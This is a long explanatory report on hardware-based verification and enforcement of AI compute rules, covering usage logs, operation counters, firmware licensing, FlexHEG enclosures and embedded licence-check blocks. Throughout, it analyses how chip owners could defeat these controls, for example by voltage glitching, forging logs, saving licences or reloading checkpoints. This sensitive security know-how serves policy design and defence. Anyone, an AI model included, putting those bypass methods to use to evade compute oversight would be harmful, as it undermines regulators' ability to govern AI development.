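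If 5 training steps in 200 are false, checking 10 at random finds at least one only 23 per cent of the time. Xia and colleagues tried to improve on this by concentrating on steps whose reported figures looked unusual. The most suspicious group contained 9 of the 15 steps in which they had altered the learning rate, but only 1 of the 15 in which they had skipped the update. When the guided audit missed the false steps, it took 38 per cent longer than a random one with the same chance of finding them. Because the developer supplies the figures that guide such an audit, a chip inspectorate would do well to keep much of its sampling random.

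Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, keep a signed record of every update and replay a few. On a 2-billion-parameter model, this added at most 19 per cent to training time and 11 per cent to memory use. Their practical version assumes that the trainer cannot forge or extract the workings of a disguised program running on the trainer's own machine. That assumption may be good enough for the public research leaderboard they built, but a state would have far more means and motive to reverse-engineer the program.

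Zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement without revealing the data behind it, could eventually replace the trusted cluster. According to *zkLLMPoT* (2026), early practical versions mostly handled simple statistical models such as logistic regression. The paper offers a proof about the finished weights of a large language model. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) distinguishes such proofs from proofs that the developer carried out each training step correctly. An inspector with an unexplained snapshot needs to know how the model was made, so a proof that it reaches a certain score would not be enough.

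All these methods examine a run that the developer has declared, so even a perfect transcript is no evidence that no other run took place. To check for undeclared runs, inspectors need the chips' own logs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rated the feasibility of on-chip weight logging as medium and put it one to five years away. In February 2026, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues noted in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* that even the H100 has no built-in sealed logging.

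### Counting operations instead

A simpler log would record only how much work a chip has done. The counters already on AI chips could provide this count, and Ansari reports that those on the H100 also cover data transfers, memory accesses and power. A regulator could add up the operations and compare the total with what the developer declared, without handling any weights.

The counters are useful when nobody is trying to cheat. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Nvidia's engineers use them to find wasted capacity. They multiply the share of time a chip's matrix units are active by its clock speed as a fraction of the maximum. Across 608 training jobs, the result had a correlation of 0.78 with the training software's figures. In one job on 288 GPUs, the software reported 54 per cent of peak performance but the counters showed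 about 26 per cent, because the software had miscounted the operations in an unusual model design. A hardware count can therefore expose a false declaration, at least when the error is innocent.

Anyone with full control of the host machine, including a dishonest owner, can reset, forge or suppress these debugging counters, as Monfared and colleagues point out. More sophisticated uses of a chip's readings have the same weakness. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, identified training with 98.2 per cent accuracy, but their method works against the hardware's owner only if the chip prevents the owner from altering the readings.

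Even an accurate count gives a regulator less information than a snapshot, because the total doesn't show whether a thousand chips trained one large model or a hundred small ones. Ansari favours adapting the counters for domestic regulation of cooperative providers, but considers them the weakest metering design against an adversary. That seems right, since a rival state would have little information besides the count, while a domestic regulator would have more.

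### What a flaw in the log costs

Inspectors could detect some flaws by counting empty logs. If chips take one snapshot every ten days on average, about 5 per cent of working chips will have an empty log after 30 days by chance. Inspectors who examine 300 chips should therefore expect about 15 empty logs, and 60 would be strong evidence that something was suppressing snapshots. After 90 days, even one empty log would be suspicious, because a working chip has only about a 1 in 8,000 chance of having one.

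A forged log is harder to spot. A developer that can write to the log can fill it with hashes from a genuine, declared run, and these will match that run's transcript. Inspectors might then notice only that the declared runs do not account for all of the chips' working time or electricity use.

The chips keep working after someone discovers the flaw, so the owner loses no business and a foreign buyer need not fear a shutdown. But every record made since the flaw became exploitable is now doubtful, and perhaps nobody knows when that was. A firmware update protects only future records, because the weights that used to be in a chip's memory are gone. Shavit also expects that an owner might delay an update until just before an inspection, and suggests making chips attest earlier that they have installed it.

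The rest of the system still works, so inspectors can visit, the registry lists the chips, and developers have their transcripts. Hashes that reached an outside server before the flaw became exploitable remain good evidence. Inspectors could also use a sensor that does not depend on the chip. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, measured the current flowing into a GPU and flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the recorded intervals of prohibited training, including training disguised in five ways. The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few for a reliable estimate, but at that rate a thousand sensors would raise more than a hundred false alarms an hour. The method also needs an accurate recording of the permitted work for comparison.

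Shavit argues for starting early partly because security flaws often take several rounds to find and fix. This is a good reason to begin with a log, as long as nobody relies on the early records for anything important. A regulator that has called the first year a trial can admit a flaw without much embarrassment. But if two rival states have already used that year's logs to certify each other's compliance, the same flaw leaves each unsure what the other did.

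### Detecting a violation and preventing one

A log can reveal a violation but cannot stop it. Shavit's estimates allow for discovery up to 30 days after a training run ends. By then the developer may have copied the weights, which Shavit concedes could happen without detection, and people could use the model on consumer hardware. Discovery after the run is too late for a rule meant to keep a dangerous model from existing.

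Inspectors can try to catch a run early by sampling continuously and aiming to detect it at a fraction of the forbidden size. But halving the target size doubles the number of inspections needed. Under Shavit's worldwide assumptions, detecting a 10<sup>25</sup>-operation run at a tenth of its size would take about 2.3 million inspections a year and some 2,300 inspectors. Detecting a run ten times larger at a tenth of its size would take only the original 232 inspectors, so early detection is realistic only for the very largest runs.

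Other methods are quicker. *PoTS* (2025) proposes checking steps during training, but this requires the trainer's participation, so it cannot uncover a run that the trainer conceals. When Kimpson hid training among permitted work, the current monitor took a median of three seconds to detect it. Someone would still have to act on the alarm. A regulator could order a domestic company to stop, but a rival state could only protest or retaliate. Metering that stops the chip itself would remove the delay in responding, but it would also stop lawful work if the meter were wrong.

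A log can also deter violations. A company that faces a 90 per cent chance of discovery and a ruinous fine will probably not start. Deterrence is weaker if the developer expects the finished model to be worth more than any penalty, and it fails against a government that no longer cares about appearing to comply. Such a government would turn the inspectors away. Shavit would treat that refusal as a sign of guilt, so the other side would be warned, but training would continue on the chips.

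## Offline licensing by firmware update, and the plans for a staged rollout

Unlike a usage log, offline licensing could stop or slow a violator's chips, because each chip needs a new signed licence from time to time. A regulator can stop a chip by issuing no more licences, without having to reach the chip or even know where it is. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) therefore describes the scheme as a pause button that governments could press after the hardware is already in use.

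Some versions of offline licensing require new chips, but Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, worked out the simplest version that a chipmaker might deliver as a firmware update, even to chips it had already sold. The design checks only whether a chip has a licence, not what it computes. This is a minimal first step in engineering terms, but it gives a regulator the power to switch off chips that a customer owns.

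### How a chip obtains and uses a licence

1. The owner reads the identity number of each chip and sends the list to the regulator, through a web portal or even by email. The regulator can also ask who owns the chips, where they are and what they are for.
2. If the regulator approves, it writes a small file for each chip. The file contains the chip's identity number, a licence number and an allowance in clock cycles, the ticks of the chip's internal clock. The regulator signs the file with its private key.
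3. The chipmaker's servers pass the files to the owner. If a cluster has no outside connection, someone can carry the files in on a physical drive, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests.
4. When the chip starts, it checks its firmware and then looks for a licence. It accepts one only if the identity number is its own, the licence number is higher than any it has used before, the allowance is plausible and the signature matches the regulator's public key. The firmware contains that key, so the owner cannot replace it without breaking the chipmaker's signature on the firmware.
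5. The chip records the licence number in protected memory and adds the allowance to a meter, which counts down as the chip runs. At zero the chip halts and looks for another licence. If it finds none, it refuses to compute anything until it gets one.

Petrie chose clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and because the aim was only to switch chips on or off. O'Gara and colleagues list other quantities a chip could meter, including energy, arithmetic operations and data moved to memory. Metering several at once would make tampering harder and give regulators alternative measures if AI training changed. Clock cycles are a cruder measure, since an hour of weather forecasting uses as much of the allowance as an hour of training.

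The sample licence in Petrie's paper allows 10<sup>15</sup> cycles. A chip running at 2 billion cycles a second would use that up in just under six days. The licence has no expiry date, so an owner could save licences to use after the regulator stops issuing them. Petrie suggests regulators require attestation that a chip has used its old licences before they issue more. An expiry date would also help, but the chip would then need a clock that the owner could not turn back.

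A chip that holds some spare licences can keep working if a renewal arrives late, but each spare delays the effect of a refusal to renew. A chip with a new 30-day licence and three spares could run for another four months after the regulator decides to stop it.

### What the hardware must already have

The design depends on three fairly common security features. The first is firmware verification, which makes the chip reject any firmware its maker has not signed. Without it, an owner could install firmware with no licence check.

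Rollback protection stops an owner from reinstalling older firmware that the maker signed before licensing began. The chip keeps a counter that can only go up, and it rejects firmware with a version number below the counter. After the update, someone has to confirm that the counter has increased, ideally by attestation, which may require the maker to add a field to the chip's signed report.

The chip also needs secure memory to store its identity number and a record of used licences when the power is off. If the owner could copy this memory and restore the copy later, the record would omit any licences used since the copy was made, and the chip would accept them again. Signing the record would not prevent this, because the old copy would also have a valid signature.

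Nvidia's product brief for the H100 mentions firmware authentication and rollback protection. Petrie infers that the chip also has secure memory, since it must store the minimum firmware version somewhere. But the brief doesn't specify how much of that memory is free, and too little could severely limit the scheme. Petrie proposes recording used licences in fuses, which can't be restored once the chip blows them, and guesses that tens or hundreds of bits might be available.

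Suppose a chip has room for 100 licences. Six-day licences would use up that room in about 19 months. For the chip to last five years, each licence would have to cover at least 18 days, or more if the chip restarted often, because every restart requires a new licence and the rest of the old one is lost. Longer licences solve the space problem, but they also let a stolen chip run for longer.

A chip without suitable memory could request approval each time it started. The request would contain a single-use number, as in attestation, so the owner could not reuse an old approval. In a data centre with no outside connection, though, someone would have to carry requests out and replies back in after every restart.

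### How much computing a licence allows

A licence limits the total work a chip can do before somebody has to approve more. Suppose 10,000 chips can each perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, and each has a licence for 30 days of running, which is 2,592,000 seconds. The most they can do is

10<sup>15</sup> × 10,000 × 2,592,000 ≈ 2.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations

A real training run would achieve less, because chips rarely work at full speed. The ceiling is still more than twice the EU AI Act's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> training operations. Ansari notes that the Act presumes a general-purpose model trained with that much computation poses systemic risk. To keep these chips below the threshold between approvals, the regulator would have to issue licences lasting no more than 11 days. The limit applies only to each licence period, so it has no effect if the regulator renews every licence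 automatically.

The firmware design builds on work at the think tank RAND. RAND's *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (Kulp, Gonzales and colleagues, 2024) examined two ways to limit the use of exported chips, along with the attacks that might defeat them. One was offline licensing, and the other, which Ansari calls "Fixed Set", allows fast communication only within a chosen group of chips. According to Ansari, a chip whose licence expires under RAND's version of licensing slows to 1 per cent of its performance instead of stopping. Intel On Demand is a commercial precedent, since it requires customers to buy licences to unlock certain functions of a processor.

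At 1 per cent, 10,000 chips do the work of 100. In 30 days they could perform at most 2.6 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, slightly less than it took to train GPT-3. That would be of little use to a leading AI company, but 100,000 unlicensed chips could reach 10<sup>25</sup> operations in 116 days. The benefit of leaving 1 per cent is that an honest owner whose renewal goes wrong can still run diagnostics. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests softening the effect in another way, by letting an unlicensed chip perform a basic set of safe actions.

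Licensing could be useful even if it did not detect smuggling by itself. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) describes a reported case, similar to the alleged DeepSeek scheme, of a smuggler using a shell company in Malaysia to send 2,400 AI chips to China. Under the assumptions above, a 30-day licence would have let those chips perform about 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations before they needed renewal. The shell company could have applied for renewal as though the chips were still in Malaysia, so the regulator would have needed another inspection or a location check to learn that they were in China. Once it knew, it could have stopped the chips without recovering them.

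### Physical attacks, and why Petrie would deploy it anyway

Petrie acknowledges that a firmware update leaves the chip open to physical attack. An owner might tamper with the wires that feed the meter, or disable the mechanism that halts the chip. The chip could compare several meters and cancel the rest of its licence if their readings differed. How well it could protect the halting mechanism depends on details of the chip that its maker has not published.

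Petrie favours going ahead mainly because such attacks may need expensive equipment and may be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. If a technician needed two days for each chip, modifying 10,000 would take about 90 years of one person's work. An attacker who opened one chip also could not learn how to forge licences for the rest, because the chip holds only the regulator's public key, which is used to check signatures and cannot be used to produce them.

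Ansari's later analysis weakens the point about expense. Voltage glitching briefly disturbs a chip's power supply so that the chip makes a mistake, perhaps when it should reject a licence. Ansari thinks commercially available tools could carry out such attacks on licence checks and allowance counters. The attacks would still have to work on every chip in a cluster, and keep working. But if someone built a reliable glitch into a cheap add-on board, the estimate of 90 years would no longer mean much.

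A software bug would spread even faster. The chip accepts any signed firmware whose version number is at or above its counter, so an owner who finds a flaw in one release can keep that release and exploit it indefinitely. Petrie recommends testing firmware thoroughly before release and, if a flaw emerges, issuing a corrected version that also raises the counter. CNAS sees licensing as a way to make owners install such corrections, since a regulator could refuse a new licence to any chip that had not updated. That would work for many bugs, but not for one that let the owner skip the licence check, because the owner would no longer need a licence.

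Stolen keys could also defeat the whole scheme. A thief with the regulator's private key could issue licences, and a thief with the chipmaker's could sign firmware that did not require them. Petrie suggests requiring each licence to carry signatures from several regulators, such as two out of three. If, for illustration, each regulator had an independent 1 per cent chance of having its key stolen in a given year, the chance that a thief could forge licences would fall from 1 per cent to about 0.03 per cent. The chipmaker's key would remain a single point of failure unless it received similar protection.

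Petrie also wanted people outside the chip industry to examine the design, because chipmakers have an interest in keeping it cheap and avoiding disruption to customers. Chipmakers could pay rewards to researchers who privately reported flaws, or governments could relax export controls on the chips if nobody found a serious flaw. A regulator would decide who got a licence, not the chipmaker, a separation that Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence lacks.

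Petrie estimated that engineers could build a proof of concept for firmware licensing in three months and a more robust version in six, and that chipmakers could deploy it within a year. More secure hardware would take two to four years. The firmware and hardware versions could use the same licence format, laws and application process, so starting with firmware would give a regulator a working licensing office before the more secure chips arrived. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), which presents Petrie's later design with thousands of licence-checking blocks in the silicon, still describes firmware as the fastest route.

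### A rollout in three stages

CNAS had proposed a similar sequence in January 2024, and it was more specific about how far to rely on each stage.

| Stage | Protection against the owner | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Licences in firmware | The chip's existing security features | An extra precaution on exports already planned to places with a high risk of diversion |
| Tamper-evident hardware | Interference leaves lasting traces | Places where inspectors can occasionally examine the chips |
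| Tamper-proof hardware | Interference fails or disables the chip | Places where inspection is difficult or unreliable |

The later stages centre on a hardened security module in every high-performance data-centre AI chip. The module would stop the chip from running unless its firmware was valid and up to date and, where the rules required a licence, the licence was current. CNAS wanted the Commerce Department to decide where a chip could be exported based on its security features. Some chips might qualify for export only to countries that inspectors could visit. Hired attackers and people competing for public prizes would test each stage before the government relied on it somewhere more hostile.

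The weakest version would go to places where smuggling is likely, but the chips would have been exported there anyway, so if the firmware failed, the government would be no worse off than if it had never asked for a licence check. Petrie proposed a bolder exchange, in which chipmakers would adopt licensing because it let them sell to customers whom export controls would otherwise exclude. If the firmware failed under this arrangement, those customers would have chips that they got only because a regulator trusted the firmware.

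Other plans are also staged, though not all begin with licences. When CNAS returned to the subject in December 2024, it gave location verification as an example of something governments could implement immediately. It recommended more research on mechanisms for "higher-stakes applications" and warned that rushing them might force a choice between security and usability. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* proposes staggered compliance dates because some mechanisms may take years of research to implement securely. Exporters would also have to report regularly on whether their chips still met the conditions.

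RAND's 2025 workshop on hardware mechanisms found that narrow designs were more feasible and less risky than broad ones. Lennart Heim, who co-wrote RAND's 2024 paper, has urged people to temper their enthusiasm for such mechanisms. His caution is harder to dismiss than a chipmaker's objection because he helped develop the idea.

Petrie's design makes only one decision, but a faulty licence check can stop a data centre, whereas a faulty location report produces only a wrong entry in a database. If one chip in a thousand failed to renew its licence each month, a cluster of 10,000 would lose ten chips a month until someone fixed them, and a training job that depended on those chips might stall.

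### How long secure hardware would take

CNAS estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to develop secure enough hardware. Ansari, drawing on the full CNAS report, adds about four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. If work began in January 2027, development would finish between July 2028 and January 2031, and the hardware would become widespread between July 2032 and January 2035.

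A firmware version begun on the same day could be in use by January 2028, if Petrie's estimate is right. It would then be the main form of licensing for at least four and a half years and perhaps seven. A government that chose it as a stopgap should therefore expect to rely on it for years and to deal with several rounds of attacks.

These dates are rough. Petrie's figure for secure hardware comes from CNAS, so the two estimates are not independent, and both date from 2024. Engineers might now finish the design sooner, but the second period depends mostly on how quickly owners buy new chips. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) considers it possible to verify rules on data-centre AI within a few years by a different route. States would install narrow-purpose verification hardware in data centres and set up a separate data centre that both sides had checked. The hardware could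 be installed without waiting for owners to replace their existing chips.

Meanwhile, O'Gara and colleagues point out that manufacturers are producing more and more chips without any of these mechanisms. Once chips with the mechanisms began to ship, the older ones would become a smaller share of the total as production grew, but they would not disappear. The 10,000 chips in the example above amount to less than 0.1 per cent of the computing capacity that Epoch AI estimated for January 2026. Even after a successful rollout, a developer might assemble a large cluster from older chips, until they failed or became too slow to be useful. O'Gara and colleagues therefore consider methods that work on existing chips especially valuable, and the ability to work on those chips is the strongest argument for a firmware update.

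### Installing the control before anyone needs it

The long lead time is also a reason to build a dormant capability, a control that is built into chips at manufacture but stays switched off until needed. CNAS noted that the security features "need not be used immediately" after governments mandate them. O'Gara and colleagues argue more generally that because nobody can predict which rules will be desirable, researchers should prepare tools that governments can later choose whether to use.

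Suppose chips with a dormant licence check go on sale in July 2028, and governments decide in January 2031 that they need licensing. They could switch on the check in chips sold over the previous two and a half years. If work began only in January 2031, the first suitable chips would arrive in July 2032 at the earliest and would not be widespread until 2036. That would be nearly useless against a danger that might develop within a year or two.

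The saving depends on who can switch the control on. If the owner must install new firmware to activate it, an owner who objects can keep the old version. Rollback protection would not prevent this, because it does not force a chip to move to a later version. The regulator could threaten to block future purchases, which might persuade a cloud company, but not a smuggler, to install the update.

A control that works against an unwilling owner must be partly active from the beginning. The chip might need a licence from its first day, with an allowance so generous that nobody would notice it, and the regulator could then tighten the terms at the next renewal. Or the chip might accept an activation signal that the owner could not block, although that would be hard to guarantee in a data centre with no outside connection. Both arrangements give an outsider power over the chip from the day of sale,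 so buyers have most reason to fear the versions that would be most useful in an emergency.

Disclosure would remove some of that fear. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for location checks on chips, describes a backdoor as hidden, undocumented access and a kill switch as a way to deactivate a chip remotely. By those definitions, a dormant licence check that the maker had fully documented would not be a backdoor, but it would be a kill switch as soon as anyone other than the owner could activate it. Nvidia would then have to withdraw its statement that its chips should not have kill switches, and China already suspects that American chips can be shut down remotely.

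Keeping the control secret would avoid the argument only until a researcher found it. The discovery could do more harm than disclosing the control at the time of sale, because buyers would have reason to doubt everything else the maker had told them. They might stop trusting its identity certificates or lists of approved firmware, even if both were sound. A rival state would probably assume that there were other hidden controls, and no inspection could prove it wrong.

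If Petrie is right about the H100, an update could add a licence check even to a chip sold with no dormant control, so buyers cannot avoid the problem entirely by choosing such a chip. But the owner can decline the update. A dedicated control that the owner cannot refuse would remove that protection, even if its design were published.

Letting several governments issue licences might reassure buyers more. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* mentions an arrangement in which a licence from any government in an agreed group would be enough. If the buyer's own government belonged to the group, the United States could not shut down the buyer's chips on its own. But it also could not stop that government from licensing a training run that the United States considered dangerous. The arrangement therefore suits a seller worried about smugglers better than one worried about the buyer's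 government.

A dormant control is also untested in ordinary use. Running a licence check for two years on a few thousand chips would expose it to power cuts, lost files and careless administrators, and its makers could fix some of the resulting problems. If the check first ran in an emergency, all of these problems would appear at once, on perhaps millions of chips. Attackers, meanwhile, would have had access to the hardware since it went on sale, and those who found a flaw would have good reason to keep it secret until the control was switched on. Rewards for reporting flaws would bring some of them forward, but are unlikely to sway a state preparing to break an agreement.

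These problems are a reason to use the control on a small scale and leave it dormant elsewhere. A government could require real licences on a limited set of exports, with generous allowances, and publish the results. It would learn how often renewals failed and which attacks people tried. Foreign buyers would dislike this too, but they could observe the control they were judging.

### What a weak first stage can cost

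People may still trust the first stage too much, even if the work is done in public. Ansari warns that proposals which ignore determined attackers can create a false sense of security and delay better alternatives. Petrie instead expects early firmware licences to speed up the move to secure hardware. Neither has evidence from a trial, and both outcomes are plausible. A new licensing office might press for stronger chips because it kept finding weaknesses in the old ones. Or a chipmaker might argue that a costly redesign was unnecessary because the firmware already met the legal requirement.

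How secure the licensing must be depends on what a government gives up in exchange. If it allows the sale of 100,000 chips that it would otherwise have blocked, and the buyer then defeats the licence check, those chips could perform up to 2.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations every 30 days. A later firmware fix would not recover them. O'Gara and colleagues think that regulators might need extremely high confidence before relaxing export controls, and would probably want several layers of defence even then. Firmware with an acknowledged weakness to physical attack does not provide that confidence.

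A government can limit the damage by deciding in advance when the first stage will end. The rules could state that chips with only firmware licensing will qualify for export until a certain date, and that later shipments must have tamper-evident hardware. Chipmakers would then have a reason to keep working on the redesign, and buyers would know from the start what the next requirement would be.

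## Workload limits built into silicon: guarantee processors and embedded security blocks

A firmware licence can stop a chip, but not based on what the chip is computing, and an owner with the right equipment may be able to bypass it. Two more ambitious designs would build the controls into the hardware. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, would seal each AI chip in an enclosure with a second processor that applies rules to the chip's work. Embedded security blocks would spread thousands of small licence checks across the chip. James Petrie, who designed the firmware licence, worked on both.

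### A guarantee processor in a sealed enclosure

David Dalrymple of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency came up with the idea for FlexHEG, and the agency commissioned three reports on it in 2025. A FlexHEG enclosure would hold the AI chip, its memory and a guarantee processor. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes most fully a version in which all data and instructions pass through the guarantee processor on their way in and out. The processor can therefore monitor or block the work without relying on the AI chip's own circuits. It also encrypts outgoing data so that only approved chips can read it, which lets it identify which chips are working together.

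The closer the guarantee processor sits to the AI chip, the more traffic it has to handle. An H100 exchanges about 3 terabytes a second with its memory, 900 gigabytes with neighbouring chips and 128 gigabytes with the wider network. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting these flows would take about 11, 3 and 0.5 per cent of the chip's computing power respectively. They favour putting the guarantee processor in the network card, partly because technicians could fit a modified card to existing servers. A processor there would handle less of the traffic, though it might be able to read the chip's memory directly.

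The enclosure's walls would contain a mesh of fine conductors. Cutting the mesh changes its electrical resistance, and a detection circuit then wipes the secret keys. The circuit can also destroy the chip by releasing a surge from a capacitor, altering thousands of tiny fuses, or igniting a film of nanothermite, which burns very hot. A battery keeps the sensors running if someone unplugs the machine. The detection circuit is separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can set it off remotely.

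Similar enclosures already protect small cryptographic processors, but an AI chip is harder to seal. Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, so air or liquid has to get through the barrier, or the enclosure needs its own heat exchanger. Technicians also can't open it for repairs. Petrie and Aarne know of only four devices with the highest rating under FIPS 140, the US standard for such hardware. They know of no public break of any of the four, although someone broke an older IBM model. They still think state attackers could probably defeat the best enclosures available, but they can't estimate the cost per device.

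### One rule, from agreement to enforcement

Suppose several states agree that nobody may use more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train a model, which is ten times the EU AI Act's threshold. The counting scheme that Petrie and Aarne propose, combined with their suggestions for updating the rules, would work roughly like this:

1. The states write the cap into firmware for the guarantee processors, and each state signs it. The processors already hold the matching public keys, which the makers installed during assembly.
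2. Chip owners install the firmware. It expires after a set time, perhaps three months, and a chip that has no valid firmware by then locks.
3. Before a training run, the owner switches the chips off and on again to clear their memory. Each guarantee processor chooses a new session number and sets its counter to zero.
4. During the run, each processor counts its own chip's operations. When the chip sends data to another, the processor attaches a log of the operations that every contributing chip has performed. The receiving processor copies any new entries into its own log. If a chip appears in both logs, it keeps the higher count.
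5. Each processor adds up the entries in its log. If the total reaches 10<sup>26</sup>, it stops the chip.

The log lists each chip separately to avoid counting work twice. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. If each chip kept only a running total, A would add the incoming 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. With separate entries, A gets the correct total of 3,000. A log for a million chips would take up about 30 megabytes, which is very little compared with the data these chips already exchange.

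A developer might still save a half-trained model outside the system and reload it as if it were ordinary data, which would restart the count from zero. To prevent this, the processors could block large amounts of outside data until an auditor had checked where it came from or three months had passed. A developer who waited instead of submitting to an audit would need ten runs, with nine waits between them, to reach 10<sup>27</sup> operations, which would take well over two years. Honest developers would also need an audit or a three-month wait before using new training data.

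The cap could also fail without anyone defeating the hardware. A developer could train several models, each below the limit, and combine them into one system. Ansari notes that developers can also improve a finished model by fine-tuning it, typically using less than 1 per cent of the original computation, or by giving it more computation when people use it. FlexHEG would help here because the states could change what counts towards the cap without replacing chips. But processors cannot detect some distinctions. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* gives the example of a search for software vulnerabilities, which looks the same whether the user plans to repair or exploit them.

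### Who may change the rule

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) suggests giving control of the firmware, and therefore of the chips, to a few major states or blocs, all of which would have to sign any new rule. Each would have a veto, so none could use the system against another. But the state least worried about AI would decide how strict the rules could be.

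A veto also creates a risk of deadlock. If the states can't agree on new firmware before the old version expires, every chip locks. A state that had secretly found a way around the controls could refuse to sign, shutting down its rivals' chips while its own kept running. Aarne and Petrie would therefore let a smaller number of states extend the existing firmware, but that number is hard to choose. If one signature is enough, a state could agree to a stricter cap and then secretly extend the old firmware in its own data centres. If an extension takes two signatures out of three, any two states can threaten to block it.

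Voting is an alternative. If a new rule needs five votes out of seven, a state with one vote cannot block it, and the others could agree on a rule that mainly hurts that state's industry. Major powers would probably insist on enough votes for a veto, which brings back the original problem. Ansari notes that nobody has settled what should happen when a signatory doesn't respond.

The firmware's expiry date also limits how quickly a new rule takes effect. At 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second each, 100,000 chips would reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about 12 days. If the states lowered the cap just after an owner had installed firmware valid for 90 days, the owner could finish seven more such runs under the old limit. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the earliest versions might last only a month, mainly to deliver bug fixes quickly, but that would still leave time for two runs.

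Buyers might want assurance that no later vote could take away certain uses of their chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* discusses a permanent set of basic permissions, such as the right to run small clusters, that a chip would return to when its firmware expired. But nobody could force owners to correct a mistake in those permissions, so the mistake might become a permanent loophole.

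Rival states would have to trust the factories as well. Aarne and Petrie propose open designs, foreign observers on production lines and detailed examination of a random sample of finished devices. If inspectors examine one device in a thousand, they have a 63 per cent chance of picking at least one of 1,000 compromised devices, and a 95 per cent chance if there are 3,000. Two blocs that distrusted each other could also each supply a guarantee processor, and the device would lock if the two processors disagreed. That would make a secret backdoor harder to use, but it would add cost and another way for the device to fail.

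### Thousands of small licence checks

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* proposes spreading the protection across the chip in security blocks. Each block generates a random number, which the owner passes to whoever issues the licences. The issuer signs a licence that is valid only for that number. The block checks the signature and adds to its allowance, which falls by one with each operation. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops doing some small but essential job, such as adding numbers or directing data to the right part of the chip. The block loses its allowance whenever the power goes off.

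The blocks take up little space. Petrie estimates that the circuit for checking signatures needs about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors, and allows 40,000 for the whole block. For 10,000 blocks on a chip the size of an H100, which has 80 billion transistors, the share is

10,000 × 40,000 / 80,000,000,000 = 0.005

or 0.5 per cent. Ansari thinks 40,000 transistors may be too few once designers add protection against voltage glitches and against attackers who monitor a chip's power use. But even blocks five times as large would take up only 2.5 per cent of the chip. Fitting them into the layout without disrupting its other circuits may be a bigger problem than finding the space.

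The large number of blocks is meant to make attacks harder, because the attacker has to defeat most of them without damaging the circuits around them, whereas usually one weakness is enough. If a glitch had a 99.9 per cent chance of defeating each block, and the chances were independent, it would defeat all 10,000 at once only about one time in 22,000. The assumption of independence is the weak point, because a design error would appear in every copy of a block. Petrie therefore suggests mixing several designs, including some that use different cryptography and some that use none.

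The same arithmetic can work against an honest owner. If each block had a one-in-a-million chance of wrongly rejecting a licence, about 1 per cent of chips, or 100 in a cluster of 10,000, would have at least one faulty block at every renewal. Petrie acknowledges that flaws could stop legitimate work and expects the usual chip testing methods to keep the risk low.

The security blocks limit how much a chip computes, but they can't detect what it is computing or which other chips are working on the same job. To cap a training run, the issuer would have to ration licences across the cluster and rely on other evidence of how the owner used them. Petrie mentions licences for particular models or approved workloads as future work. Of the two designs, only FlexHEG could currently apply the cap described above.

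### The case for starting with enforcement

A usage log may reveal a forbidden training run up to 30 days after it ends, and a regulator then has to rely on penalties. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), a short memo that set out the original case, argues that penalties may be useless if the violation causes a catastrophe. There might be nobody left who could impose them, or no way to undo the harm. If one violation could be that serious, only a mechanism that prevents it is enough.

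The memo makes a similar argument about rivals. A government that suspects another of secretly building a more powerful model has a strong reason to speed up work on its own. The memo proposes assuring each government that nobody has the technical means to break the rules alone. A log that gives only a 90 per cent chance of detecting a violation would not provide that assurance, especially if a state thought that winning the race would put it beyond punishment.

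Building one flexible platform could also avoid a second hardware rollout. The same guarantee processor could check a chip's location, require a licence or safety tests, cap training, or keep a model's weights on approved chips. New hardware takes years to spread through data centres, so a government that introduced a narrow feature and later needed a broader one would have to wait twice. By then, chip production might no longer be concentrated enough for the government to impose the second feature.

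The first argument is hard to answer if one accepts its premise. The second is weaker because the states that binding rules would cover might refuse them. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* concedes that governments could see such rules as violating their sovereignty, and that an agreement based on reporting might be more stable. The practical argument supports building capable hardware early, but does not require starting with enforcement. The same processor could begin by signing statements such as "this model took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train", without revealing anything else about the model.

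### From no viable bypass to a compromise on security

The memo said it was essential that there be "no technically viable means to bypass the check", even by sophisticated physical tampering, unless the attempt destroyed the device. It argued that devices this secure would remove the need for chip registries, location checks and human inspectors. In *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a longer report from the same month, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) also wanted chips that could withstand attacks by states, but they were unsure how secure engineers could make them.

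By April 2025, the designers had lowered their expectations further. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* still expresses confidence that some version is feasible, but warns that "early versions may need to compromise on security" and on how sophisticated their rules are. It describes the original vision as probably infeasible for early devices, for three reasons. Processors can't check many of the properties that matter, such as whether a model is safe, and nobody can yet write reliable limits on what future updates may do. Nor could anyone justify so much trust in a device before it had been widely used. The paper therefore predicts that early devices will need occasional inspections, which require a registry of owners and locations.

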